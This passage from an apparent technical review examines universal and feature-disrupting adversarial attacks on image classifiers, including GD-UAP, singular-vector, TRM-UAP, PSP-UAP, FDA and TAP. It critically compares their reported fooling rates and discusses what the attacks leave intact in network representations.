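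The method works well on the other networks but less well on ResNet-152, where the pattern made on that network fooled it on only 37.3% of images. The boundary method fools ResNet-152 on 84.0% of images, so the low rate does not show that the network is robust. A pattern that Mopuri and colleagues made on VGG-F, using the range prior, fooled ResNet-152 on 40.72% of images, more than ResNet-152's own pattern did. So for this network, how much a pattern inflated the activations was a poor guide to whether it changed the label.

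GD-UAP is also not quite "data-free", even when it runs without the data prior. It computes the gradient without images, but Mopuri and colleagues used the fooling rate on 1,000 photographs from an unrelated dataset to decide when to stop the optimization.

### Attacking networks that do not classify whole images

The objective doesn't involve classes, so GD-UAP can attack other kinds of network without modification. Mopuri and colleagues tried it on four segmentation networks, which label each pixel as person, car, background and so on. The usual score is mean intersection over union, which is the area shared by the predicted and true regions of a class divided by the area they cover together, averaged over the classes. With the range prior, the attack cut the score of a segmentation network based on AlexNet from 46.21 to 10.37, while random noise only lowered it to 45.72. For a network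 based on ResNet-101, the score fell from 74.94 to 58.66. As in classification, the ResNet was the hardest to disrupt.

Real images helped less than expected at first, because background made up about 65% of their pixels and the attack concentrated on corrupting background features. Selecting 2,833 images with less background made the attack stronger on three of the four networks. The objective does not weight activations by their importance to the task, so that information has to come from the choice of images.

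Depth estimation is harder to attack through the output, because the network predicts a distance for each pixel and there is no class boundary to cross. Mopuri and colleagues attacked two versions of Monodepth, which estimates distances in street scenes from a single photograph. Without an attack, the version built on ResNet-50 predicted depth within a factor of 1.25 of the truth for 82.9% of pixels. A perturbation made without a prior reduced this share to 68.8%, and one made with the range prior reduced it to 46.0%. Giving every pixel the average depth from the training set would put 63.8% of pixels within the same factor.

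Which attack is stronger depends on the measure of damage. The data prior, which uses real images, left more pixels within the tolerance (70.8%) than the range prior did, but it raised the average squared relative error from 1.148 to 10.278, while the range prior raised it only to 3.292. The data prior's pattern displaced fewer pixels by much larger amounts, and often made the network miss nearby objects.

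### Measurements inside VGG-16

Mopuri and colleagues then checked whether the pattern disturbs real photographs in the way they intended. For each layer of VGG-16 they measured the relative change:

‖lᵢ(x + δ) − lᵢ(x)‖ / ‖lᵢ(x)‖

It grew steadily from the first layers to the last, and it was larger for patterns made with a prior. This fits their idea that small disturbances accumulate as each layer passes its errors on to the next. At the input to the final classification layer, the relative change and the fooling rate rose together:

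| Measure | Random noise | No prior | Range prior | Data prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative change at the classifier's input | 0.0006 | 0.867 | 1.142 | 3.169 |
| Images that change label | 9% | 45% | 63% | 78% |

A change of 3.169 means the representation moved by more than three times its original length, so its new length must be at least 2.169 times the old one. The data prior therefore inflates the representation of a photograph. The two smaller changes are compatible with inflation, but a representation could also move that far by changing direction without growing. The figure for random noise is hard to accept, because a shift of 0.06% should not change the label of one image in twelve. The table covers only four patterns and one network, so it supports a link between movement and misclassification but can't establish how general the link is.

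They also asked why making the network respond to the pattern alone should disturb its response to a photograph. The simplest answer would be that the network just adds the two responses:

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + f(δ)

In that case the shift in a photograph's activations, ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖, would equal ‖f(δ)‖, which the attack enlarges. Mopuri and colleagues compared the two quantities at the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 during the optimisation and found that they were strongly correlated but not equal. They conclude that the network may not be locally linear and that the attack exploits the correlation instead.

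The comparison is evidence against simple addition, but weaker evidence against local linearity. A network is locally linear around a photograph x if its slopes hardly change between x and x + δ. Addition also requires the same slopes to apply when the input is δ alone, but faint noise activates a different set of ReLUs than a photograph does. A network could therefore be almost linear around every photograph and still fail the test. The correlation is also less informative than it sounds, because the measurements come from successive stages of one optimisation, and two quantities that both grow during a run will be correlated whether or not they are otherwise related.

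### Networks trained on different photographs

If an inflating pattern works by exciting particular filters, it should also fool a second network that has learned similar filters from other data. Mopuri and colleagues tested this in *Fast Feature Fool*. They made patterns on networks trained on ImageNet, which mostly shows objects, and tried them on the same architectures trained on Places-205, a collection of scenes. For comparison, they did the same with patterns from the boundary method. The fooling rates changed by:

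| Architecture | Inflating pattern | Boundary pattern |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 3.96 points | 18.89 points |
| GoogLeNet | 6.10 points | 24.50 points |
| CaffeNet | 18.59 points | 30.05 points |

The inflating patterns started from lower fooling rates, so their rates had less room to fall. Even so, the inflating pattern's 3.96-point drop on VGG-16 was about 8% of its original rate, while the boundary pattern's 18.89-point drop was about a quarter of its original rate. CaffeNet's larger change may be due to the test itself, because the Places version was AlexNet, a slightly different network.

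These results suggest that networks trained on different photographs, with different classes, develop many of the same filters. Class boundaries depend on the classes, so a pattern that targets boundaries loses more of its effect when the classes change. But Mopuri and colleagues give only the size of each change, not its direction, so some fooling rates may have gone up. The Places networks also seem easier to fool in general. A pattern made directly on the Places version of GoogLeNet fooled it on 78.08% of images, compared with 56.44% for the ImageNet version. This difference could hide some of the loss from imperfectly shared filters.

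Mopuri and colleagues later used GD-UAP to attack a hybrid network whose first layers are a fixed mathematical transform, the scattering transform, which limits how much a small change in the input can grow. Only the later layers are learned. A pattern made on VGG-13 with the range prior fooled the hybrid on 30.96% of images and an ordinary ResNet-18 on 39.14%. Replacing the learned early filters with fixed ones therefore reduced the fooling rate by only about a fifth. This need not contradict the idea of shared filters, because the scattering transform responds to edges at different angles, much as learned early filters do.

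### Singular vectors of a hidden layer

Two months after *Fast Feature Fool*, Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, published a method that relies openly on local linearity. For a small change δ, the activations at layer i move by approximately Jᵢ(x)δ, where Jᵢ(x) is the matrix of slopes at image x. They look for the one pattern that moves these activations furthest over a small batch of images:

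maximise Σₓ ‖Jᵢ(x)δ‖_q^q  subject to  ‖δ‖_p = L

The solution is called a (p, q)-singular vector. When p = q = 2, it is the ordinary leading singular vector, the direction that a matrix stretches most. Khrulkov and Oseledets set p to infinity, which gives the usual limit on how much each pixel can change, and q to 10, which gives most weight to the activations that change most. This is a feature-disrupting attack, not an activation-inflating one.

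For an early layer of VGG-19 and 64 images, the full matrix would take up about 30 terabytes. The method avoids storing it by computing only products of the matrix with a vector, which ordinary gradient software can do. Starting from a random pattern, each round:

1. multiplies the pattern by the slopes, to estimate how every activation would change for every image;
2. raises the size of each change to the ninth power, keeping its sign, so that the largest changes dominate;
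3. multiplies the result by the transposed matrix, which converts it back into a preferred direction for each pixel;
4. keeps only the sign of each pixel's direction.

The final pattern moves every pixel value by the full 10, either up or down. From 64 images, Khrulkov and Oseledets obtained fooling rates of 52% for VGG-16, 60% for VGG-19 and 44% for ResNet-50. Sixteen images were enough for 56% on VGG-19. The boundary method reached about 20% from 128 images and needs roughly 3,000 to reach 60%. Khrulkov and Oseledets's patterns come from slopes alone, and their effectiveness suggests that local linearity holds well enough around photographs to be useful, even though simple addition failed in VGG-16.

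Patterns aimed at early layers caused the most misclassification. In VGG-19, a pattern aimed at the second pooling layer fooled the network on 60% of images. One aimed at a later convolutional layer fooled it on 52%, even though it changed its target layer's activations about four times as much. A larger change in activations again did not guarantee more misclassification.

The patterns look like dense arrangements of edges and resemble images that other researchers had produced to activate edge-detecting units in GoogLeNet. Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest that the attack disrupts the network's edge detection, on which later layers depend. This would explain why the pattern made on VGG-19 also fooled VGG-16 on 60% of images and ResNet-50 on 47%, more than the patterns made on those networks themselves did. If all three networks detect edges in their early layers, edge-like noise should disrupt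 them all.

Yan and Tian (2025), in *Data-Free Universal Attack by Exploiting the Intrinsic Vulnerability of Deep Models*, removed the need for images. They align the pattern with the direction that each linear layer stretches most, which they calculate from the weights. If the attacker knows only half of a network's linear layers, the attack's success falls by about 4%.

### Later attacks without training images

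After Mopuri and colleagues, researchers tried inflating different quantities and using different substitutes for photographs. *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) covers an early example of each. Sam and co-workers maximised the length of a layer's activations before the ReLU. Mopuri and others synthesised a "class impression" for each class, an image of what the network has learned to associate with it, and then used these images to compute the perturbation.

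Liu, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *TRM-UAP*, work with a layer's output before the ReLU, C, and treat its positive and negative values separately. GD-UAP measures activations after the ReLU, so it can only strengthen units that are already on. Liu and colleagues maximise a ratio instead:

Σ log ‖C₊‖ − α Σ log ‖C₋‖

Here C₊ holds the positive values, C₋ holds the negative ones, and α sets their relative importance. Shrinking the magnitude of the negative values pushes some of them past zero, and the first term then increases them further. For patterns made on ResNet-152 and GoogLeNet, including the negative values raised fooling rates by around 8 to 18 points.

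Liu and colleagues leave the deeper layers out of the sums, arguing that early filters are more alike across networks. For ResNet-152, they keep only the first 30% of layers for the positive term and the first 20% for the negative one. They also replace plain noise with artificial images, including jigsaw-like arrangements of coloured regions, which become more complex as optimisation proceeds.

They found another difference between early and late layers by making two patterns on VGG-16, one using the first 80% of layers and the other using the last 20%. The network classified the first pattern by itself as a theatre curtain, and it gave most of the photographs altered with that pattern the same label. It classified the second pattern as an obelisk but most often labelled the photographs altered with it as brass. A pattern that inflates early layers seems to act like a second, faint picture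 whose features outweigh those of the photograph. This may also explain the dominant labels that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had seen, at least for patterns of this kind.

In *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior*, Lee, Song and Son (2025) treat the pattern itself as a picture. They noticed that a network can classify different parts of a pattern as different things. DenseNet-121 classified one whole pattern as a safe, but classified regions cropped from it as brain coral, a puck and a slot machine. Their method, PSP-UAP, uses such regions in place of photographs. At each step it adds noise to the current pattern, cuts out ten random regions and enlarges them to full size. It then rotates, rescales or shuffles them and updates the pattern to inflate the activations they produce, giving extra weight to regions whose predicted class the pattern has hardly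 affected.

The transformations help only because the regions have recognisable content. When Lee and colleagues applied the same transformations to plain noise, the fooling rate fell. GD-UAP's range prior, by contrast, improved the attack using noise with no content.

The table gives the fooling rates that Liu and colleagues and Lee and colleagues report for each pattern on the network it was made for. It includes SGA-UAP, a 2023 output attack that uses ImageNet images, to show how much an attacker still gains from real data.

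| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-152 | GoogLeNet | Average of five networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GD-UAP, re-run in 2023 | 90.01% | 45.96% | 45.87% | 70.88% |
| TRM-UAP | 94.30% | 67.46% | 85.32% | 86.39% |
| PSP-UAP | 96.26% | 85.65% | 81.43% | 89.95% |
| SGA-UAP, with training images | 98.36% | 94.04% | 92.12% | 95.93% |

The first row shows that these numbers depend heavily on the set-up. With the range prior in 2018, GD-UAP fooled VGG-16 on 63.08% of images and GoogLeNet on 71.44%. When Liu and colleagues re-ran it with their own settings and software, the rate rose by 27 points for VGG-16 and fell by 26 for GoogLeNet. Comparisons within the table are therefore more reliable than comparisons with the earlier papers. In the table, the fooling rate for ResNet-152 has risen from about 46% to about 86%.

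A pattern made without data can fool networks it wasn't made on more often than a pattern made with data. Lee and colleagues' data-free pattern for ResNet-152 fooled the other four networks on an average of 77.7% of images, compared with 69.1% for SGA-UAP's. For patterns made on GoogLeNet, SGA-UAP did slightly better. However, Lee and colleagues did use 1,000 ImageNet training images to test and choose some of their method's settings.

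Other evidence suggests that texture matters more than large shapes. *Texture Re-scalable* (2024) reports higher fooling rates from perturbations made by designing a small texture and repeating it across the whole image. The rates rose for both data-free and data-based methods in tests on eight convolutional networks. Filters in early layers respond only to small areas, so a repeated texture can excite the same filters everywhere at once.

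### Whether inflation works on modern architectures

Nearly all these results come from convolutional networks designed between 2012 and 2019. Lee and colleagues also tried two designs from 2022. ConvNeXt-B is a convolutional network that borrows several ideas from transformers, and DeiT3 is a vision transformer, which divides an image into square patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other. The fooling rates were:

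| Pattern made on | Tested on ConvNeXt-B | Tested on DeiT3 | Average on five older networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 86.57% | 13.94% | 59.49% |
| DeiT3 | 19.98% | 9.54% | 43.05% |

Inflation clearly still works on ConvNeXt-B, where *TRM-UAP* reached only 40.71%. It has almost no effect on DeiT3, where the fooling rate of 9.54% is about what random noise achieves on VGG-16 or ResNet-152. However, the pattern made on DeiT3 excites filters in other networks, and it fools the older ones more than four times as often as it fools DeiT3.

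Layer normalisation may be part of the reason. This step in transformers rescales activations to a standard size, which cancels uniform growth, the kind that left the label unchanged in the two-activation example. It can't be the whole explanation, because ConvNeXt-B uses it too. Lee and colleagues say these methods fail because researchers developed them for convolutional networks, and that universal attacks with access to data have the same problem. The background section of *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer* (2026) still mentions the limitations of such methods on vision transformers.

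Networks trained on perturbed images are also hard to fool. Lee and colleagues tried their ResNet-152 pattern on two such networks, both from the Inception family, and fooled them on 19.8% and 13.1% of images. Using a pattern made for a different network lowers the rates somewhat, but the same pattern fooled GoogLeNet, an Inception network without this training, on 76.00%.

Disrupting a transformer's inner layers seems to work better than inflating their activations. In *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack*, Kuvshinova, Tsymboi and Oseledets (2024) repeated the singular-vector attack on newer networks, using 256 images and choosing the best layer for each network. The attack fooled the transformers ViT-base and DeiT-base on 26.01% and 31.1% of images, not far below the 35.93% for ResNet-152. The lowest rate was 13.49%, for the convolutional network EfficientNet-B3, so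 resistance to these attacks is not unique to transformers.

Their own version changes only 5% of the pixels, but by up to the full brightness range, so the changes are easy to see. It raised the rate to 52.5% for ViT-base and 94.84% for ResNet-152, but only to 15.22% for EfficientNet-B3. In ViT-base, targeting the first transformer layer worked best, and the altered pixels formed a grid along the borders between the patches the network divides the image into.

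## 2017–2019: What output attacks leave intact inside the network

An output attack might make a classifier label a photograph of a dog as a car. The deeper layers may then hold activations typical of a car, or they may still hold activations typical of a dog, altered just enough to change the label. In the second case, a caption generator that reuses those layers might still work on the altered image. Two groups studied which of these happens between 2017 and 2019, and their answers look contradictory.

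### Attacked images move towards the target class

Dong, Su and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, made ten attacked versions of each of the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set. As targets they chose the ten classes to which AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18 gave the lowest average probability. For a target class t, the attack solves:

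minimise λ‖x′ − x‖ + J₁(x′, t) + J₂(x′, t) + J₃(x′, t)

Each J is one network's loss, so the altered image has to fool all three. The constant λ sets how strongly the attack avoids large changes to the image, but the attack has no fixed limit per pixel. None of the three networks gave the correct label to more than 0.32% of the 500,000 attacked images.

To find out where these images lie in representation space, Dong and colleagues took the last convolutional layer and computed two ratios of average distances:

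r₁ = (attacked image to images of its original class) / (between images of the original class)

r₂ = (attacked image to images of the target class) / (between images of the original class and images of the target class)

An unaltered image of the original class scores about 1 on both. The attacked images averaged:

| Network | r₁ | r₂ | r₁ after adversarial training | r₂ after adversarial training |
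|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.07 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| VGG-16 | 1.26 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| ResNet-18 | 1.34 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.87 |

In VGG-16, an attacked image is 26% farther from images of its original class than they are from each other (a ratio r₁ of 1.26), and 27% closer to the target class than images of the original class are. The first figure understates the shift because ordinary images of a class are spread out around its centre. If the same ratio for squared distances is r₁², an attacked image lies about √(2r₁² − 1) times as far from the centre as an ordinary member. This gives 1.1 for AlexNet, 1.5 for VGG-16 and 1.6 for ResNet-18.

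Dong and colleagues overstate the AlexNet result when they conclude that the attacked representation is far from the original class. The ratios also don't show which class is nearer, because their denominators differ. In VGG-16, the attacked image is closer to the target class only if the distance between the two classes is less than 1.73 times the distance between two images of the original class.

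The attacked images also don't become typical members of the target class. Dong and colleagues fitted a Gaussian distribution to each class's training images, then measured how well each test image fitted the distribution for the class the network predicted. This separated attacked images from real ones with a score of 0.82 for AlexNet, 0.85 for VGG-16 and 0.93 for ResNet-18, where 0.5 is chance.

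Individual units changed in a similar way. One unit near the end of VGG-16's convolutional layers responded most strongly to birds' heads in real photographs. The attacked images that excited it most showed all sorts of objects, and the attack had made the network label most of these images as birds. Attacked photographs of birds did not excite it. Dong, Bao and colleagues (2019) measured the share of units whose active regions overlap with a labelled kind of object, in a shorter paper also titled *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*. The share fell from 34.6% on real images to 6.4% on attacked ones in VGG-16, and from 33.8% to 6.1% in ResNet-18.

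The 2017 paper also tested adversarial training with an added penalty on the distance between the clean and attacked representations. This brought both ratios closer to 1, but the comparison favors the retrained networks because the penalty applies to the same layer used to compute the ratios, and the attacked images were generated using the original networks. The retrained VGG-16 classified 45.7% of those images correctly, but only 10.2% of images attacked by the fast gradient sign method with a budget of 5.

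### Reconstructions that still show the original

Dong and colleagues expected the altered representations to cause errors in other tasks too, such as object detection. In 2019, Ganeshan and colleagues took nearly the opposite view, arguing that output attacks leave much of the original content in the deep layers, where other systems can still use it.

They tested three output attacks, all based on projected gradient descent (PGD), a close relative of the iterated fast gradient sign method. The attacks differ in their objective:

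- PGD-ML lowers the probability of the class the network currently predicts, the "most likely" one.
- PGD-CW, based on an objective by Carlini and Wagner, raises the score of the strongest rival class above that of the predicted class.
- PGD-LL raises the probability of the least likely class.

Ganeshan and colleagues then used feature inversion to reconstruct images from the attacked representations. For VGG-16, they attacked a photograph with PGD-LL and inverted the last three convolutional layers and the pooling layer after them. The reconstructions looked very similar to those from the clean photograph. A reconstruction from a late layer of Inception-V3 after a PGD attack also looked very similar to its clean counterpart.

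How much this proves depends on the inversion method, which they took from Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*. Its objective, for a candidate image x, is:

minimise ‖φ(x) − φ₀‖² / ‖φ₀‖² + λR(x)

Here φ₀ is the representation to invert, and R is the image prior, a penalty on features that natural photographs rarely have, such as abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. The search starts from random noise and doesn't use the original photograph. R favours smooth images in general but can't supply a particular object in a particular place, so a recognisable dog in the same place as in the photograph must come from the representation.

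The finer detail is less reliable. When Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted the class scores of an AlexNet-like network with a strong prior, the reconstructions contained recognisable parts of the original objects, and their scores differed from the target scores by 8.5% on average. With a prior a hundred times weaker, the error fell to 5.3%, but they report that reconstructions barely resemble natural images when the prior is greatly weakened. Much of the photographic appearance therefore comes from the prior.

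Ganeshan, B.S. and Babu (2019) describe a further adjustment in *Supplementary for FDA*. Their reconstructions at first consisted mostly of fine, high-frequency patterns that people could not interpret, even when the representations matched well, so they strengthened the broad, low-frequency part of each gradient step. A trained inversion network could add even more to the reconstruction, because it learns its own prior from its training images (*Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, 2015).

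A failed reconstruction is weaker evidence than a successful one. The attacked photograph, which still looks like the original to a person, perfectly solves the matching part of the problem because φ₀ is its representation. If the search returns something unrecognisable, it has missed this solution, perhaps because the prior penalises the attack's faint noise. The original content no longer guides the search, but φ₀ could still contain it in a form the search cannot use.

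### The Feature Disruptive Attack

Ganeshan and colleagues designed the Feature Disruptive Attack (FDA) to remove the content that output attacks leave behind. Each channel of a convolutional layer is one filter applied at every position in the image. For each layer, the attack:

1. takes the clean image's activations and averages them across channels at each position;
2. puts activations above their position's average into a supporting group S, and those below it into a second group, N;
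3. measures the Euclidean length of each group for the altered image, over all positions together;
4. changes the pixels to increase the difference between the logarithms of these lengths.

The objective for layer i, and the sum over all K layers that the attack maximises, are:

Lᵢ = log ‖φᵢ(x′) on N‖ − log ‖φᵢ(x′) on S‖

maximise L₁ + L₂ + … + L_K  subject to  ‖x′ − x‖∞ < ε

Suppose a layer has one position and four channels, with clean activations of 6, 3, 1 and 0. The average is 2.5, so S contains the first two channels and N the other two. Their lengths are 6.71 and 1, so L is −1.90. If the altered image produces 3, 2, 4 and 3, the lengths become 3.61 and 5, and L rises to 0.33. The third channel, which was weak for the original image, is now the strongest.

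Doubling all four activations would leave L unchanged, because the difference between two logarithms depends only on the ratio of the lengths. Uniform growth therefore doesn't help FDA, unlike GD-UAP, which increases all activations. When Ganeshan and colleagues adapted GD-UAP to attack one image at a time with a budget of 8, it fooled ResNet-152 on 76.1% of images and PNASNet, a network designed by automated search, on 48.2%. FDA fooled both networks on 100% of images.

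The split is only a rough guide to which activations support the prediction. A high activation can count against the predicted class, depending on the weights of later layers, which the attack does not use. Ganeshan and colleagues acknowledge this but found the approximation good enough. The fooling rate did depend on the choice of average. On Inception-V3, with a budget of 4, it was 100% using the mean across channels and 85% using the median of the whole layer.

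Disrupting every layer is not always the best way to change a label. Madry and co-workers adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. On that network, FDA with a budget of 8 had a fooling rate of 7%, while PGD-CW reached 29%.

### Distances just before the readout

To compare the attacks numerically, Ganeshan and colleagues measured the cosine distance between clean and attacked representations at the pre-logit layer, the input to the readout. Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are perpendicular, the maximum for activations that are never negative. With a budget of 8 and ten steps, the averages over 1,000 images were:

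| Network | PGD-ML | PGD-CW | PGD-LL | FDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Inception-V3 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| PNASNet | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.85 |

FDA moves the representation farthest in every row, but its lead ranges from 0.21 for ResNet-152 to 0.03 for PNASNet. With a budget of 16, PGD-LL moves PNASNet's representation farther than FDA does, by 0.87 to 0.85.

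The output attacks also change the direction of the last representation considerably, so the table doesn't support the idea that they leave it almost untouched. A distance of 0.60 corresponds to an angle of 66 degrees, and 0.81 to 79 degrees. It is hard to say how much of the original content remains at such angles without a baseline, such as the distance between two unrelated photographs.

### The ranks of the old and new labels

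A fooling rate treats all wrong labels alike. An attack that turns one breed of terrier into another counts the same as one that turns a terrier into a bus. Ganeshan and colleagues therefore rank all classes by probability, before and after the attack, and record two positions for each misclassified image:

- New Label's Old Rank (NLOR) is the rank that the new label had before the attack. A high value means the network switched to a class it had found implausible.
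- Old Label's New Rank (OLNR) is the rank that the original label has after the attack. A high value means little support for it remains in the scores.

If a network changes its answer from "terrier" to "bus", bus was 700th before the attack and terrier is third after it, then NLOR is 700 and OLNR is 3. For ResNet-152, with 1,000 classes and a budget of 8, the averages were:

| Attack | Fooling rate | NLOR | OLNR |
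|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-ML | 99.9% | 41 | 427 |
| PGD-CW | 99.9% | 33 | 85 |
| PGD-LL | 99.7% | 969 | 307 |
| FDA | 100% | 594 | 686 |

The fooling rates are almost identical, but the ranks are very different, partly because PGD-LL targets the class ranked last, which guarantees a high NLOR. Its OLNR is more informative. The original class still ranks above more than two-thirds of the others on average, even though the network now assigns the image to what was its least likely class. With a budget of 4, the original class has an average rank of 90. The readout computes each score as a weighted sum of the pre-logit activations, so those activations must still contain evidence for the original class.

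A class unrelated to the image would be expected to rank in the middle on average. FDA pushes the original label below that, so the representation still depends on what was in the photograph. Someone who knew about the attack could treat an unusually low rank as a clue to the true class.

### Captions and style transfer from attacked images

Caption generation tests whether another system can use the remaining content. Ganeshan and colleagues chose Show-and-Tell, which passes an image representation from Inception-V3 to a second network that writes a sentence. Its developers took an Inception-V3 trained on ImageNet and trained it on captioning for another two million steps. The attacker had only the original ImageNet version.

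The table gives CIDEr scores, which measure how closely a caption's wording matches captions written by people. MI-FGSM is an output attack that carries part of each gradient step into the next.

| Attack | Budget 4 | Budget 8 | Budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-ML | 71.72 | 47.95 | 35.25 |
| PGD-LL | 80.41 | 47.13 | 23.58 |
| MI-FGSM | 63.20 | 49.23 | 38.33 |
| FDA | 16.33 | 4.90 | 3.35 |

Without an attack the score is 103.21, and with pure white noise as the image it is 2.84. At a budget of 8, output attacks reduce the score to a little under half its original value, while FDA makes the captions almost as bad as those for noise. SPICE, which compares the objects and relationships mentioned in the captions, falls from 18.07 to between 9.45 and 10.02 for the output attacks, and to 2.04 for FDA.

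The extra training made the captioner's version of Inception-V3 different from the one under attack, so some captions may have survived because the attack transferred poorly. Ganeshan and colleagues also ran the test with access to the captioner. PGD-ML then lowered the score from 94.90 to 31.70, FDA lowered it to 4.14, and an attack designed for captioning lowered it to 10.80. PGD-ML, an output attack, still left about a third of the score, so poor transfer can't explain all of the difference between it and FDA.

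Dong and colleagues were therefore right that a changed representation would harm other tasks, but some useful content does survive, as Ganeshan and colleagues claimed. How much survives depends heavily on the budget. With a budget of 16, PGD-LL cuts the captioner's score by more than three-quarters.

Style transfer redraws a photograph in the style of another picture, often a painting. The method by Gatys and co-workers searches for an image whose deep features match the photograph's in content and the painting's in style. Ganeshan and colleagues report that photographs altered by PGD worked as well as clean ones, while FDA severely damaged the results. They show example images but give no scores. Because the method normally takes the content from a middle layer, the result is weak evidence about the last layers.

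Faster style-transfer networks produce the finished picture directly and have no class scores for a PGD attack to use. FDA can attack their inner layers without being modified. In the examples, the resulting pictures kept the style but lost object edges and fine detail.

### How far the two findings conflict

Both papers studied VGG-16, so differences between networks can't explain the disagreement. Both also looked at the network's last convolutional layers and used attacks aimed at very unlikely classes. But Dong and colleagues fooled three networks at once and set no limit on the change to each pixel, which may have moved the representations farther. They also averaged over 500,000 images, while Ganeshan and colleagues show reconstructions for individual examples.

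The papers' measurements conflict less than their conclusions do. Ganeshan and colleagues measured a cosine distance of 0.81 for PGD-LL on VGG-16, which is consistent with Dong and colleagues' view that the representation moves a long way. Dong and colleagues' accuracy figures also show that some content survives. ResNet-18 labeled only 0.02% of the attacked images correctly, but the true class was among its top five for 20.35%. The top-five figure was 10.72% for VGG-16, and guessing would give 0.5%. Sabour and colleagues likewise found that their label-based images kept many of the source image's active units.

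An attacked image's representation can be closer to another class and still contain enough information for inversion to recover the original object. Suppose one activation responds to dogs and another to cars, so that a typical dog has the representation (10, 0) and a typical car has (0, 10). An attacked dog at (6, 9) is 9.8 from the typical dog and 6.1 from the typical car, but its dog activation is still at 60% of the usual value. Inversion might recover the dog, and a captioner might mention it, even though the classifier outputs "car".

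The two kinds of content can also occupy different parts of the image. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) describes an attack that made a classifier label a photograph as a sombrero. The attack changed the predictions for enough patches that "sombrero" won when the network averaged all the patches, even though the others still supported the correct class. This is a single example, but it shows that an average can move to the target class while some positions still hold the original content.

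Later measurements suggest that an output attack's effect on a layer depends mostly on the layer's depth. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) trained a separate linear classifier, called a probe, on each layer of a ResNet-152 adapted to CIFAR-10, then attacked the network's output with a budget of 8. The probes' accuracy fell only slightly until the last layers, and the probability of the target class rose only in those layers. Output attacks thus leave most of this network's layers close to their original state, so the dispute is mainly about the last few.

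Attacks on internal representations can also cause their sharpest changes in late layers. *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (Islam, Chacko and colleagues, 2025) used a feature-matching attack to bring a 12-layer vision transformer's final representation of one image close to that of another. The clean and attacked representations stayed similar in the first three layers, drifted apart gradually in the next six and separated sharply in the last three.

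Fort and Lakshminarayanan also attacked the probes. When they fooled a probe on a middle layer, its accuracy fell to zero, but probes on later layers still mostly gave the right answer. Later layers compute their activations from the middle ones, so the information the later probes used must have passed through the attacked layer, unless a connection bypassed it. A probe can therefore fail completely on a representation that still contains the original content.

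## From 2018: Perturbing middle layers to fool other models

An attacker who can't see a network's weights has to compute the attack on a surrogate network and hope that it transfers. Attacks that work well on the surrogate often transfer badly. Zhou and colleagues used Inception-V3 as the surrogate, with a perturbation budget of 16. The iterated fast gradient sign method (I-FGSM) cut Inception-V3's accuracy to 0.01%, while the one-step version left it at 26.9%. But VGG16 still classified 66.0% of the images from the iterated attack correctly, compared with 57.7% of those from the one-step attack. The extra steps seem to fit the attack to details of Inception-V3 that VGG16 doesn't share.

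From 2018 onwards, several groups tried to avoid such details by attacking the middle layers of the network. *Intermediate Level Adversarial Attack for Enhanced Transferability* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2018) suggests that different networks learn similar simple features in their early layers but diverge at some later layer, where each represents complex features in its own way. The best layer to attack would be the last one before they diverge. If so, comparing how well attacks on different layers transfer also gives a rough idea of how deep the similarity between two networks goes. The evidence is indirect, because the victim network receives only the altered image and may misclassify it for reasons unrelated to the attacked layer.

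### Distances at every layer

*A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) credits Zhou and colleagues with first showing that larger distances at inner layers can improve transfer. Their attack, TAP (short for transferable adversarial perturbations), maximises the sum of three terms:

J(x′, t) + λ Σₖ ‖T(φₖ(x′)) − T(φₖ(x))‖ + η Σᵢ |Rᵢ(x′ − x)|

The first term is the ordinary loss, with the network's current prediction t as the label. The second adds up how far the representation moves at each layer, after rescaling every layer's activations to between 0 and 1. The function T takes the square root of each activation, which reduces the influence of large ones. Raising an activation from 0 to 0.04 then counts as much as raising one from 0.64 to 1.

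The third term favours smooth perturbations. R replaces each pixel's change with the average change over a 3 by 3 square. Changes of +16, −16 and +16 in neighbouring pixels mostly cancel, while three changes of +16 keep their full size. Zhou and colleagues argue that convolutional filters similarly average out rapidly alternating noise, so it rarely affects another network's prediction.

With Inception-V3 as the surrogate, the victims' accuracies were:

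| Victim | No attack | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM (with momentum) | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 86.8% | 66.0% | 45.9% | 29.4% |
| Inception-V4 | 97.6% | 67.7% | 47.3% | 22.1% |
| Inception-ResNet-V2 | 100% | 70.2% | 50.7% | 24.7% |
| ResNet-V2 | 89.6% | 76.8% | 61.8% | 46.9% |

Smoothing can't explain most of this improvement. When Zhou and colleagues added only the smoothing term to the ordinary loss, the attack did slightly worse than I-FGSM on Inception-V4 and Inception-ResNet-V2. The smoothing term did help against adversarially trained networks.

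Zhou and colleagues added the distances because the gradient of the output loss can become extremely small as it passes back through a deep network. The attack uses only the gradient's sign, so small size alone should do little harm. But when several terms are summed, those with larger gradients determine which way most pixels move, so the inner layers probably account for much of TAP's perturbation. VGG16 has fewer layers and much larger gradients, and TAP gained little when VGG16 was the surrogate. Against Inception-V4, it did slightly worse than I-FGSM, leaving the model with an accuracy of 28.1% compared with 24.5%.

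### Matching a target image at one layer

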